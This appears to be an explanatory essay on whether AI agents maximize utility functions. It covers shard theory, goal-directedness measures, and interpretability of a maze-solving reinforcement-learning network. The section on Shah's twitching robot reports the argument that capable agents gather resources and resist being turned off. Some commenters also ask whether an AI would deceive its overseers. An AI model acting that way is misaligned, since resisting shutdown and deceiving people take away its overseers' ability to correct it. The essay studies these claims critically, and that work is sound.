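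The two-shard agent's weights differ between contexts, which conflicts with the theorem if the juice shard values only total juice and the friend shard values only total hours. Both shards would then be indifferent between the second and third histories in the table, which each bring 4 juices and 3 hours. The agent as a whole would have to be indifferent too, but its context-indexed utilities are 14 and 10. To satisfy the theorem, we have to say that the juice shard values a juice in the kitchen twice as much as one in the park. This moves the context out of the weights and into what each shard values, which is a legitimate choice about how to describe the agent.

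A more serious problem is that the sum can give the wrong answer when the agent's choices affect which contexts it enters. Suppose the agent scores only the options in front of it. In the kitchen it can take X, which scores 7, or Y, which scores 4. If it takes X, it stays in the kitchen, where only half a juice is left, scoring 1. If it takes Y, the friend brings it to the park, where its best option scores 7.

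| First choice | Score now | Score later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Y | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The agent takes X, because 7 is more than 4, while the sum favors Y by 11 to 8. The sum describes an agent that plans ahead to get into contexts where its shards will score highly, and this agent doesn't plan ahead. If we gave later scores less than half their full weight, the sum would favor X. But if the best option in the park scored 100, the weight would have to be below about 3%, so the right discount depends on what the environment offers.

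The sum can be wrong even for an agent that plans ahead. If the two-shard agent from earlier thinks ahead in the kitchen, it would give up to 1.5 juices to stop itself from choosing Y in the park, because it judges the park choice by its kitchen weights. The context-indexed function applies the park weights to whatever the agent gets in the park. By those weights, Y scores 7 and X with one juice less scores 5, so giving up a juice to avoid Y looks like a mistake.

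*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes an axiom that excludes this kind of conflict by requiring the decision maker to always agree with their future self, even when preferences depend on the full history. The two-shard agent violates this axiom if we infer its preferences from the scores it computes, but the conflict disappears if we use the 0/1 function U instead. Suppose the agent's policy is to buy the commitment when someone offers it and to choose Y in the park when nobody does. Then U gives 1 to both the history in which the agent pays to avoid Y and the history in which it takes Y.

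### From histories to sums of rewards

Reinforcement learning usually uses a much more structured kind of utility, in which each step earns a reward and the utility of a history is the sum of these rewards. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) worked out which further axioms lead to this form. They assume that the state of the world contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next, and they describe a history as a sequence of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

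The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone don't require the utilities of different histories to be related. An agent that satisfies them could prefer juice to company after turning left and the reverse after turning right, even if both turns led to the same place.

Their first additional axiom, memorylessness, forbids this. It requires that the agent can ignore how it got to its current state when it compares possible futures. It follows that a utility function ranks futures in the same way whether or not we put a given transition t in front of all of them. Two utility functions that represent the same preferences can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so

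u(t, then future) = r(t) + m(t) × u(future)

The constant r(t) is a reward for the transition, and m(t) is a multiplier on everything that comes later.

To get an ordinary sum, the multiplier has to be 1. This requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which implies that the agent can optimize one part of a history while ignoring the parts that are already fixed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a more general condition called temporal γ-indifference, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from one transition to another. It is easiest to understand when γ is 1. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent gets a wonderful future or a dull one, and we have to put an extra transition, such as an hour in a waiting room, in front of one of them. The axiom says that the agent doesn't care which future we delay. If γ is less than 1, delaying a future shrinks its value by that factor,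 and we get

u(t, then future) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(future)

This is the discounted sum of rewards standard in reinforcement learning. The theorem is that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the four original axioms and temporal γ-indifference.

The strongest axiom in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh is path-obliviousness, under which only the start and end of a history matter. The utility is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of states. They suggest that chess and freestyle swimming fit this axiom, but gymnastics does not, because the whole performance counts.

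The robot that takes ten steps left or right along a line illustrates how much structure each axiom adds. A utility function over its complete walks contains 1,024 numbers. If the state is just the robot's position, there are 19 positions from which it might take a step, each with two possible steps, so a sum of rewards requires only 38 numbers. Adding path-obliviousness reduces this to 21, one for each position the robot can reach. The 0/1 function can single out the walk that goes two steps left and back, then three steps right and back. No sum of the 38 rewards can do this, because a robot that makes the right-hand trip first takes the same steps from the same positions, so it gets the same total.

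We can see what a sum of rewards rules out with the kitchen and the park. Suppose someone wants the agent to make different choices in the two rooms and doesn't mind which way round. A utility function over histories can give 1 to X then Y and to Y then X, and 0 to the other two. For a sum of rewards to do this, both of the totals

r(kitchen, X) + r(park, Y) and r(kitchen, Y) + r(park, X)

would have to be larger than both of the totals

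r(kitchen, X) + r(park, X) and r(kitchen, Y) + r(park, Y)

But the first two add up to the same amount as the last two, so this is impossible. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a general theorem of this kind: in any finite environment where the state is enough to predict what comes next, there is a way to divide the deterministic policies into good and bad that no reward based on the latest state can reproduce. The usual solution is to add information to the state. If the state in the park includes what the agent chose in the kitchen, a reward can favor the opposite choice.

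The two-shard agent can be described more simply. Its choices depend only on the current state, as long as the state includes the room. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that any deterministic policy of this kind fits a simple reward that gives +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. This runs into Krueger's problem if a wrong action can make the history longer, but using 0 and −1 avoids it. If the juice shard weakened after each juice, the state would also have to include how much the agent has drunk.

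Shards that discount the future at different rates are harder to combine into a sum. Pitis gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5, but its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. If we add up the two kinds of value, working every day is worth 3.00, while playing today and working from tomorrow on is worth 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

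Pitis proves that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. When two plans are equally good for play, the agent has to choose between them by work alone, so it has to discount the future at the rate for work, and vice versa. No single discount rate can do both, so the combined preferences can stay consistent over time only if the reward depends on the past. Pitis's solution adds one parameter per objective to the state, which lets the agent carry out the plan of playing once and then working. The 0/1 function doesn't need these parameters, but if we build it from what the procrastinator actually does, it gives 1 to playing forever.

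## If some utility function always fits, does saying so explain anything?

Saying so explains nothing on its own. The 0/1 function from the previous section fits every deterministic policy, so knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function over histories doesn't help us predict what it will do next. The claim becomes informative only when we limit what the function can depend on or how complicated it can be.

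Suppose the two-shard agent could be in any of ten rooms, and in each room it chooses between X and Y, two bundles of juice and company. It could make those ten choices in 1,024 ways. If it strictly prefers one bundle regardless of the room, it has to pick that bundle in every room, which leaves only 2 of the 1,024. If it maximizes some function over histories, which can also depend on the room, all 1,024 remain possible.

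### The twitching robot

Shah used the 0/1 construction against a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a very intelligent agent won't make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so it will maximize expected utility. Expected utility maximizers tend to gather resources and resist being turned off, because both help with almost any goal. So we should expect a very intelligent agent to do both.

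Shah's counterexample is a robot that just twitches. We could build one by connecting a random number generator to some motors. Whatever twitches come out, some utility function gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other, and the robot has maximized it. If the robot breaks down after an hour, it has maximized a function that gives 1 to breaking down after an hour. Yet it gathers no resources and leaves its off switch alone. (A robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible would be another matter, since it might well stockpile spare parts.)

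AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point, that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that history highest. The coherence argument therefore needs another premise, for example that people will want to build AI systems that pursue goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply offers another such premise, that training weeds out agents that prefer to run in circles. Neither Shah nor AI Impacts takes the need for an extra premise to mean that advanced AI is safe.

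### What counts as an outcome?

Philosophers ran into the same problem well before AI researchers did. In an example by John Broome, which Mamou discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), a man called Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. His preferences run in a circle, which transitivity forbids. But Maurice has an explanation. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If we treat these as two different outcomes, the circle disappears, and he ranks his options like this:

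home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

Maurice's explanation sounds reasonable, but we could explain anyone's choices this way. If we can redescribe an option every time it comes up, no set of choices violates transitivity. Broome calls this the emptiness problem and suggests two rules that would solve it. One is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other is to split outcomes as finely as we like, but require the agent to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Looking like a coward might justify a preference, but the color of the travel brochure presumably wouldn't.

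Both rules require somebody to judge which preferences are rational in themselves. This conflicts with a view that goes back to David Hume, that preferences are irrational only if they clash with each other or rest on false beliefs. Whether preferences are rational also seems like the wrong question to ask about a trained network, because we want to know what its preferences are, and they may not be reasonable.

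Shah recommends the philosopher James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) as a more thorough version of his own argument. Dreier's test doesn't require us to judge the preferences. We ask Maurice whether he cares what the alternative to staying home was. If he does, he should also be able to compare options that he could never face together, such as mountaineering and "home instead of Rome". If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care about the alternatives, his preferences are irrational.

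We can apply this test to the two-shard agent because we wrote down how it scores plans. If X is three juices and an hour with the friend, the agent gives 7 to both "X, chosen in the kitchen" and "X, chosen in the park" when it is in the kitchen, and 6 to both when it is in the park. It is indifferent between the two descriptions in either room, so by Dreier's test they are the same outcome. An agent that liked juice more in the kitchen because the kitchen was hot would pass the test, since it would prefer to drink its juice there wherever it was when we asked. The test therefore distinguishes an agent that has preferences about its context from one whose preferences change with its context.

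Mamou thinks the test gives the wrong answer in some cases. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she does so because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed home. The outcome that has to be split is therefore Rome, not home, so she may well fail a test about staying home even though her choices make sense. Alanis is like Mauricette but also happens to prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. She passes, although that preference isn't what makes her choices circular. Dreier could reply by testing every possible comparison, but then people would have to answer a great many strange questions before we could call them rational.

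The test is even harder to use on AI systems. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "home instead of Rome", so we can't learn his preference from his behavior and have to ask him. A mouse can't answer, and a language model's answer may not match whatever drives its choices.

AI researchers often adopt a simpler restriction, counting only states of the world as outcomes, not the agent's actions. One commenter suggested this to Shah, who first wanted to know why an AI system would have such preferences. There may be good reasons, such as that its developers rewarded it for results, but those reasons come from facts about the training, not from the theorem.

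### Does it make the description shorter?

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses something. Nobody describes a bottle cap as an expected utility maximizer, though we could, because it doesn't help. We do describe chess programs that way, because we can predict a program's next move much more quickly by thinking about how to win at chess than by working through its source code on paper. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if describing it as an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it.

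Efficiency can be measured by time and effort, as with the chess program, or by length. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over. We could also write one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the twitch that maximizes a utility function which happens to favor what the robot does. The second program is much longer and predicts nothing extra. Fernandez compares using it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

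This standard suits von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Shah regards as a result about compact descriptions. Consider all the plans that bring the two-shard agent between 0 and 9 juices and between 0 and 9 hours with the friend. There are 100 such plans, which make 4,950 pairs. A full list of the agent's choices in the kitchen and the park would have 9,900 entries. If its choices in each room are transitive, we can replace the list with two rankings of 100 plans. And if we know that it adds up weighted amounts of juice and company, we need only two exchange rates and a rule for ties. A context-indexed utility function is therefore a very good description of this agent by Fernandez's standard, while the 0/1 function is a bad one because it contains the entire list. (The brevity standard can't tell us whether to call the two exchange rates a utility function or a pair of shards, since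 the program that makes the predictions is the same.)

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Fernandez answers that switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This hardly matters for a complicated system, but for a mouse or a thermostat, the translator could be longer than either program we are comparing, so the result could depend on the language.

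Krueger gave a different reason to care about description length. A policy with no pattern is a lookup table too large to build for a realistic environment. A table with an entry for every sequence of 300 yes-or-no observations would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any AI system we can build must therefore have a shorter description than such a table. Shah agreed with the general idea but pointed out that the twitching robot has a short description too. Physical limits rule out policies with no pattern, but the shortest description of a remaining policy may not involve a goal.

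Shah agrees that this helps to explain what people mean by goal-directedness, but objects that as an argument for AI risk it would also apply to laptops. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but that gives them no reason to worry that it will take over the world. One commenter replied that a mouse is also goal-directed but not dangerous, so danger must depend on how powerful an optimizer the best description of a system contains. This seems right, but it makes goal-directedness only part of an argument about risk, and it still counts the laptop as goal-directed, at least for an owner who predicts it this way.

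Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, liked the definition but doubted it would help with the question people most want answered, which is whether a proposed AI system would deceive us. To find out whether a utility function describes the system efficiently, we would have to work out the system's behavior and compare it with that of many possible maximizers. If we could do that, we could just check the behavior for deception.

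### Scoring the predictions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

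To calculate it, we need to know what behavior a utility function predicts. We can't assume that the agent always takes the best action, because an agent can have a goal and still make mistakes. So for every level of average utility that an agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, this gives

P(action) = exp(β × EU(action)) / Σ exp(β × EU(each available action))

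where EU is expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more and more often. The score is

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P(action taken) − log(1 / number of available actions)]

with the sum running over the agent's decisions.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, and we want to score it against a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes from setting β to log 2, which makes exp(β) equal to 2 and exp(−β) equal to ½. The predicted probability of moving toward the cheese is then 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. The average log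 probability of the mouse's moves is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

while guessing at random gives log ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19, which is the mouse's MEG. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, we can make β as large as we like, so the average log probability approaches 0 and the score is 0.69. That is the maximum for one choice between two options.

Multiplying the utilities by 2 doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels the change. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that always missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always getting it. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

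A mouse that behaves more like an agent made of shards might go toward the cheese when the grid is light and away from it when the grid is dark. Suppose the grid is light half the time. If the utility function values cheese the same way in light and dark, our prediction has to give the same probability p of moving toward it in both. The average log probability is ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p), which is highest when p is ½. That is no better than chance, so the mouse scores 0. But if the utility function gives +1 to cheese in the light and −1 to cheese in the dark, we can predict every move, and the mouse scores 0.69. The definition permits this because MacDermott and colleagues let the utility function depend on things the agent can't influence. Their example is an AI system that follows instructions, whose goal makes sense only if we include the instruction.

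The score also depends on where we watch the mouse. If the grid is light 80% of the time, the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, and "cheese is good" scores 0.19. If the grid is always light, the same hypothesis scores 0.69, and the data contain no evidence that the light matters. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment.

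If we allow any utility function over histories, every deterministic policy gets the top score. With the 0/1 function for that policy, the predicted probability of each action it takes approaches 1 as β grows, and the log of that probability approaches 0. Each decision then adds the log of the number of available actions, which is the most it can add. A robot that follows a fixed program of 1,000 twitches to the left or right would score 693, the maximum for 1,000 such choices.

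So how much a utility function explains depends on which inputs we allow it to have. Our mouse can be in four situations, since the grid is light or dark and the cheese is on the left or right. It has two possible moves in each, so there are 16 deterministic policies. The table gives the best scores for three of them and the number of policies that reach 0.69.

| The utility function can depend on | Always seeks cheese | Seeks in light, avoids in dark | Always goes left | Policies with the top score |
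|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 16 |
| Cheese and light | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| The whole history | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 16 of 16 |

Adding the light to the utility function therefore doesn't make it empty, because a perfect fit still excludes 12 of the 16 policies. With ten kinds of surroundings instead of two, only 1,024 of about a million policies would fit perfectly. However, if the mouse enters an eleventh kind, the context-indexed function predicts only that it will either consistently seek the cheese there or consistently avoid it.

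MacDermott and colleagues say that any measure of this kind needs some way to avoid the trivial result that some utility function always fits. They don't let the utility function depend on the agent's own actions, which is why they see little point in scoring a language model against the text it outputs. They also mention the alternative of penalizing complicated utility functions, as Fernandez would. Either way, someone has to choose the restriction before looking at the score.

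### Which goal does a high score support?

Even with a sensible restriction, the utility function that best predicts an agent may not be the one it learned from. MacDermott and colleagues tested a grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal region beyond it, and calculated the optimal policy for each size as they widened the goal region from one square to four. The policy's score against the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier goal leaves more ways to do well by accident. But when they trained a neural network to find whichever utility function over states best predicted the policy, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the real reward did.

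Rajcic and Søgaard regard this kind of ambiguity as a basic problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not go for cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. We can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and often we can't tell from the behavior we have seen whether that detail belongs there. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property of a system, and that the scores measure only how well a formal model fits the system.

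*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, views the same fact more favorably. It uses such measures to define goal-directedness, and argues that they answer the worry about interpretation by making explicit which candidate objectives the score is relative to. But it adds that a high score shows only that the behavior fits some objective, not that this objective is the agent's own. These two positions seem closer than they sound. Two researchers who agree on the environment and on which utility functions to consider will calculate the same score for the mouse, but they can't tell from the score whether they considered the right functions.

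Another difficulty is that MEG doesn't separate what an agent wants from what it can do. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese in the light but can't find it in the dark, where it moves at random. Its score is 0.35, half the maximum, because nothing can predict its moves in the dark. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a measure that corrects for ability:

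GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the agent is capable of − random performance)

Each mouse scores +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and moving at random averages 0. The mouse that can't find cheese in the dark averages 0.5, which is the best it can do, so its GD is 1. The mouse that deliberately avoids cheese in the dark averages 0 but could have averaged 1, so its GD is 0.

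In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied this measure to eight language models, all long since superseded. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument as often as it liked. To find out what each model was capable of, they also asked it to estimate the height of a single block. Most models did this reasonably well, but in the full task they often took too few measurements, and most fell short of a GD of 1. The triviality problem doesn't arise here because the experimenters name the goal in advance, but this also means they can't use the measure to discover a goal that nobody thought to name.

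*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* illustrates why that matters. The experimenters asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time.

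The model may have something like a key shard, left over from text in which keys are useful, or it may have one utility function that gives a little extra for keys. If we treat the choice between the two paths as a single decision, a utility function that values keys would score about 0.06 out of a possible 0.69, while one that values only the goal square would score 0. The extra term therefore helps slightly to predict the model's behavior, but the score is no evidence for one explanation of the pull toward keys over the other.

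### Can "a shard did it" also fit anything?

A shard account can also fit any deterministic policy, if we are free to make up shards. We can imagine one shard for each situation, active only there, that bids for whatever the policy does. The twitching robot would have 1,000 shards, one for each twitch.

Pope and Turner answer that shard theory rules some shards out, because a shard has to come from past reinforcement and can't simply be made up. For example, Turner is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already spending time with them. Shard theory attributes this to past rewards for making plans, which came mostly in the company of friends, so the relevant shard is strongest there. But Pope and Turner find no rewards that could have built a shard for timidity around sunflowers, so they conclude that no such shard exists.

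Turner's other example comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many obeyed. According to Turner, people follow cruel orders in the presence of an authoritative man in a lab coat, not a bright blue painting or a dog. If people learned to defer mostly in the presence of teachers, doctors and other authorities, their deference shards should be strongest around someone who looks like one. Evidence that people become unusually obedient around dogs would therefore count against shard theory.

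These examples rule out less than they seem to. One reader pointed out that sunflowers could stand for nature, or for places that are not school, work or a busy city. Someone whose past rewards linked timidity to nature might then be timid around sunflowers after all. Shards are supposed to be strongest in situations similar to the ones that formed them, so if we can choose what counts as similar after seeing the behavior, we can explain nearly anything, just as we could in Maurice's case by choosing what counts as the same outcome.

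Another weakness of the Milgram example is that most other theories predict the same thing. A person with a single fixed utility function might obey the experimenter because he seems to know what he is doing, or because defying him would be embarrassing. Nobody would expect that person to obey a chihuahua either. The example counts against the idea that shard theory fits everything, but it is hardly evidence for shards over utility functions.

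A fairer test would fix the reinforcement history first. If we train an agent ourselves and give it most of its juice in the kitchen, shard theory predicts that it will give up more company for juice in the kitchen than in the park. If it gives up the same amount in both rooms, or more in the park, the prediction is wrong. A record of past rewards also gives us some basis for guessing what the mouse will do in an eleventh kind of surroundings, which the context-indexed utility function did not. We would still need to choose in advance how to measure the similarity between surroundings, and Pope and Turner don't provide a measure.

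Some critics think shard theory isn't yet a theory. Alignment researcher Thomas Kwa called it mostly a frame that hadn't yet discovered anything. Kwa thought its interesting conclusions depended on about nine claims that are far from obvious, while its obviously true parts implied little about how powerful AI will behave. He was still enthusiastic about the frame, and objected mainly to drawing conclusions from it too early. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, was harsher. He considered it neither a theory nor a hypothesis, but a restatement of what many machine learning researchers already assume, that neural networks are just a set of heuristics.

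Turner replied that "a set of heuristics" suggests shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about how simple heuristics link up during training until they amount to intelligence. That is a real difference in emphasis, but Turner also agreed that the theory leaves a substantial gap in explaining how early reflexes grow into shards that can plan and negotiate. By then he had largely stopped writing about the theory, partly because he hadn't even confirmed that real networks develop several shards for different situations, and he had turned to experiments to find out.

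## What has been found inside a network trained by reinforcement?

The early test case was a network trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised, found signs of at least two influences on where the mouse goes. Other researchers have since found networks that plan several moves ahead. Planning is compatible with both accounts, since an agent made of shards can plan too, so we also need to know what the planning is for.

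### Cheese or corner

The network came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. It has 3.5 million parameters, and its only input is an image of the maze. In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares, and reaching it earned a reward of 10. By the end of training, the mouse got the cheese almost every time.

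Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse, which starts in the bottom left, sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right. The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same until they split at a single square. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes that had such a split and had the cheese outside the old block.

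Three distances help to predict which way the mouse goes: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. The larger each distance is, the less likely the mouse is to go for the cheese. The table shows how often a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the distances into a probability, predicts the outcome correctly.

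| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All but cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All but steps from split to cheese | 81.9% |
| All but straight line from split to cheese | 81.7% |

The three distances remove a bit more than a third of the errors. The mouse's choice therefore depends on its situation in a partly predictable way, as we would expect if a cheese shard and a corner shard were competing.

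The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese is the most interesting of the three for shard theory. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would consider only the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. But if seeing cheese nearby strengthens the pull toward it, as seeing the juice pouch does for the child, then cheese just behind a wall should attract the mouse even when the way around is long. Mini and colleagues conclude that this happens, though the evidence is rather thin. Leaving this distance out lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. They also checked 13 networks, each trained with the cheese in a corner block of a different size. Being fewer steps away made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese in all 13, while being closer in a straight line did so in nine, made no difference in three, and had the opposite effect in one.

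A single fixed utility function could explain part of this behavior. If cheese is worth 1, the corner is worth 0.9, and each step of delay shrinks either value by 1%, the mouse should go for the cheese unless the cheese is at least 11 steps farther away than the corner. This accounts for the effect of steps to the cheese, but it implies that steps to the corner matter just as much. In the study, a regression on steps to the cheese alone predicted the outcome 75.4% of the time. A regression on steps to the corner alone predicted it 70.9% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". This is only weak evidence against this particular utility function, because each regression used one distance at a time.

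A context-indexed utility function, by contrast, can assign cheese a higher value when it lies near the corner or the split, and it would then fit the mouse's choices as well as the regression does. It would also get a higher MEG score than a utility function that gives cheese a fixed value. We can therefore infer from the behavior that context matters, but we have to look inside the network to find out how.

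### Eleven channels

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, or activations, that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the activations in all 11 with activations from another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

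A broader test gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The effect was somewhat weaker than Mini and colleagues expected, but they point out that a small average can include a few large changes at squares where the choice matters.

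Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse. By setting one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value, they often got it to walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. They measured their control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps that lead straight to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

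These edits may change only where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is, not what it wants. An agent with one fixed utility function would also walk to the wrong place if somebody altered its record of the cheese's location. Another experiment fits the same interpretation. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference instead didn't make the mouse any more likely to go for the cheese.

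Better evidence for separate influences comes from combining two edits. Mini and colleagues made a similar "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a copy in which the open path reached higher into the corner. Adding it drew the mouse further toward the top right. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector, they got both effects without either interfering with the other. So one can weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner more or less independently, as one would expect if the network contained two shards. The evidence would be stronger still if someone had traced how the network combines the two pulls and how the distances set their strength.

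A follow-up post on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, made some progress on this by examining the last convolutional layer. Many channels there push the mouse up, down, left or right. They point along the route to the cheese when it is in the old training block, but often point to the top right when it is elsewhere. The mouse moves in the direction with the greatest combined push. A commenter remarked that this is basically the shard picture, and the post's author agreed. But the same channels sometimes push toward the cheese and sometimes toward the corner, so the two influences are no longer in separate parts of the network by this layer.

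We should also be careful about inferring a network's preferences from its training history. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes another maze task, in which agents learned to reach an object and later seemed to choose by color when the original color and shape no longer appeared in the same object. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports training more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version. The agents had learned to detect the object through one color channel of the image, and changing only the random seed could change which channel they used. Past reinforcement may well have produced all of these preferences, but the same reinforcement was compatible with different ones, so the history alone wouldn't have told us which to expect.

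### Was the network too weak?

One objection to the maze study is that we can learn little about capable agents from a small network trained on an easy task. A stronger learner, on this view, would have learned to search the maze for cheese and gone to it every time. Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer. Networks that Mini retrained behaved similarly. Turner also thought learned search was basically ruled out, because search is very awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network.

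The critic proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a world model along with the network that picks actions. The critic would have bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent given the same training would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the cheese task with fixed-size mazes and simpler wall placement, so a similar test should now be easy to run.

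I doubt the result would settle much. A mouse that got the cheese 99% of the time could have one fixed objective or a cheese shard that is strong everywhere. A result near 70% would be more informative, since it would mean a learned world model doesn't remove the mouse's tendency to go to the corner.

Another critic blamed the training mazes rather than the network, and predicted that the mouse would have learned to find cheese nearly anywhere if the cheese had sometimes been in the bottom right as well. The original networks offer some support for this. One was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, and another with it always in the two-by-two block there. Neither went for cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area, whereas those trained on larger blocks did. Yet according to Turner, even the network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block sometimes went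 to the top-right corner. More varied training seems to strengthen the mouse's tendency to go for the cheese without quite removing its tendency to go to the corner.

### Planning in Sokoban

Turner's remark about convolutional networks has held up less well. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner may ruin the puzzle, and planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a world model or a search algorithm. Its network is convolutional but also recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and carries information from one run to the next.

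The researchers counted the agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract a fact from a network's activations. For every square of the board, the probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box from that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends, and the agent sometimes starts with an obvious route, runs into a problem and switches to another. Its plans also improve if it has to stand still for five steps before moving.

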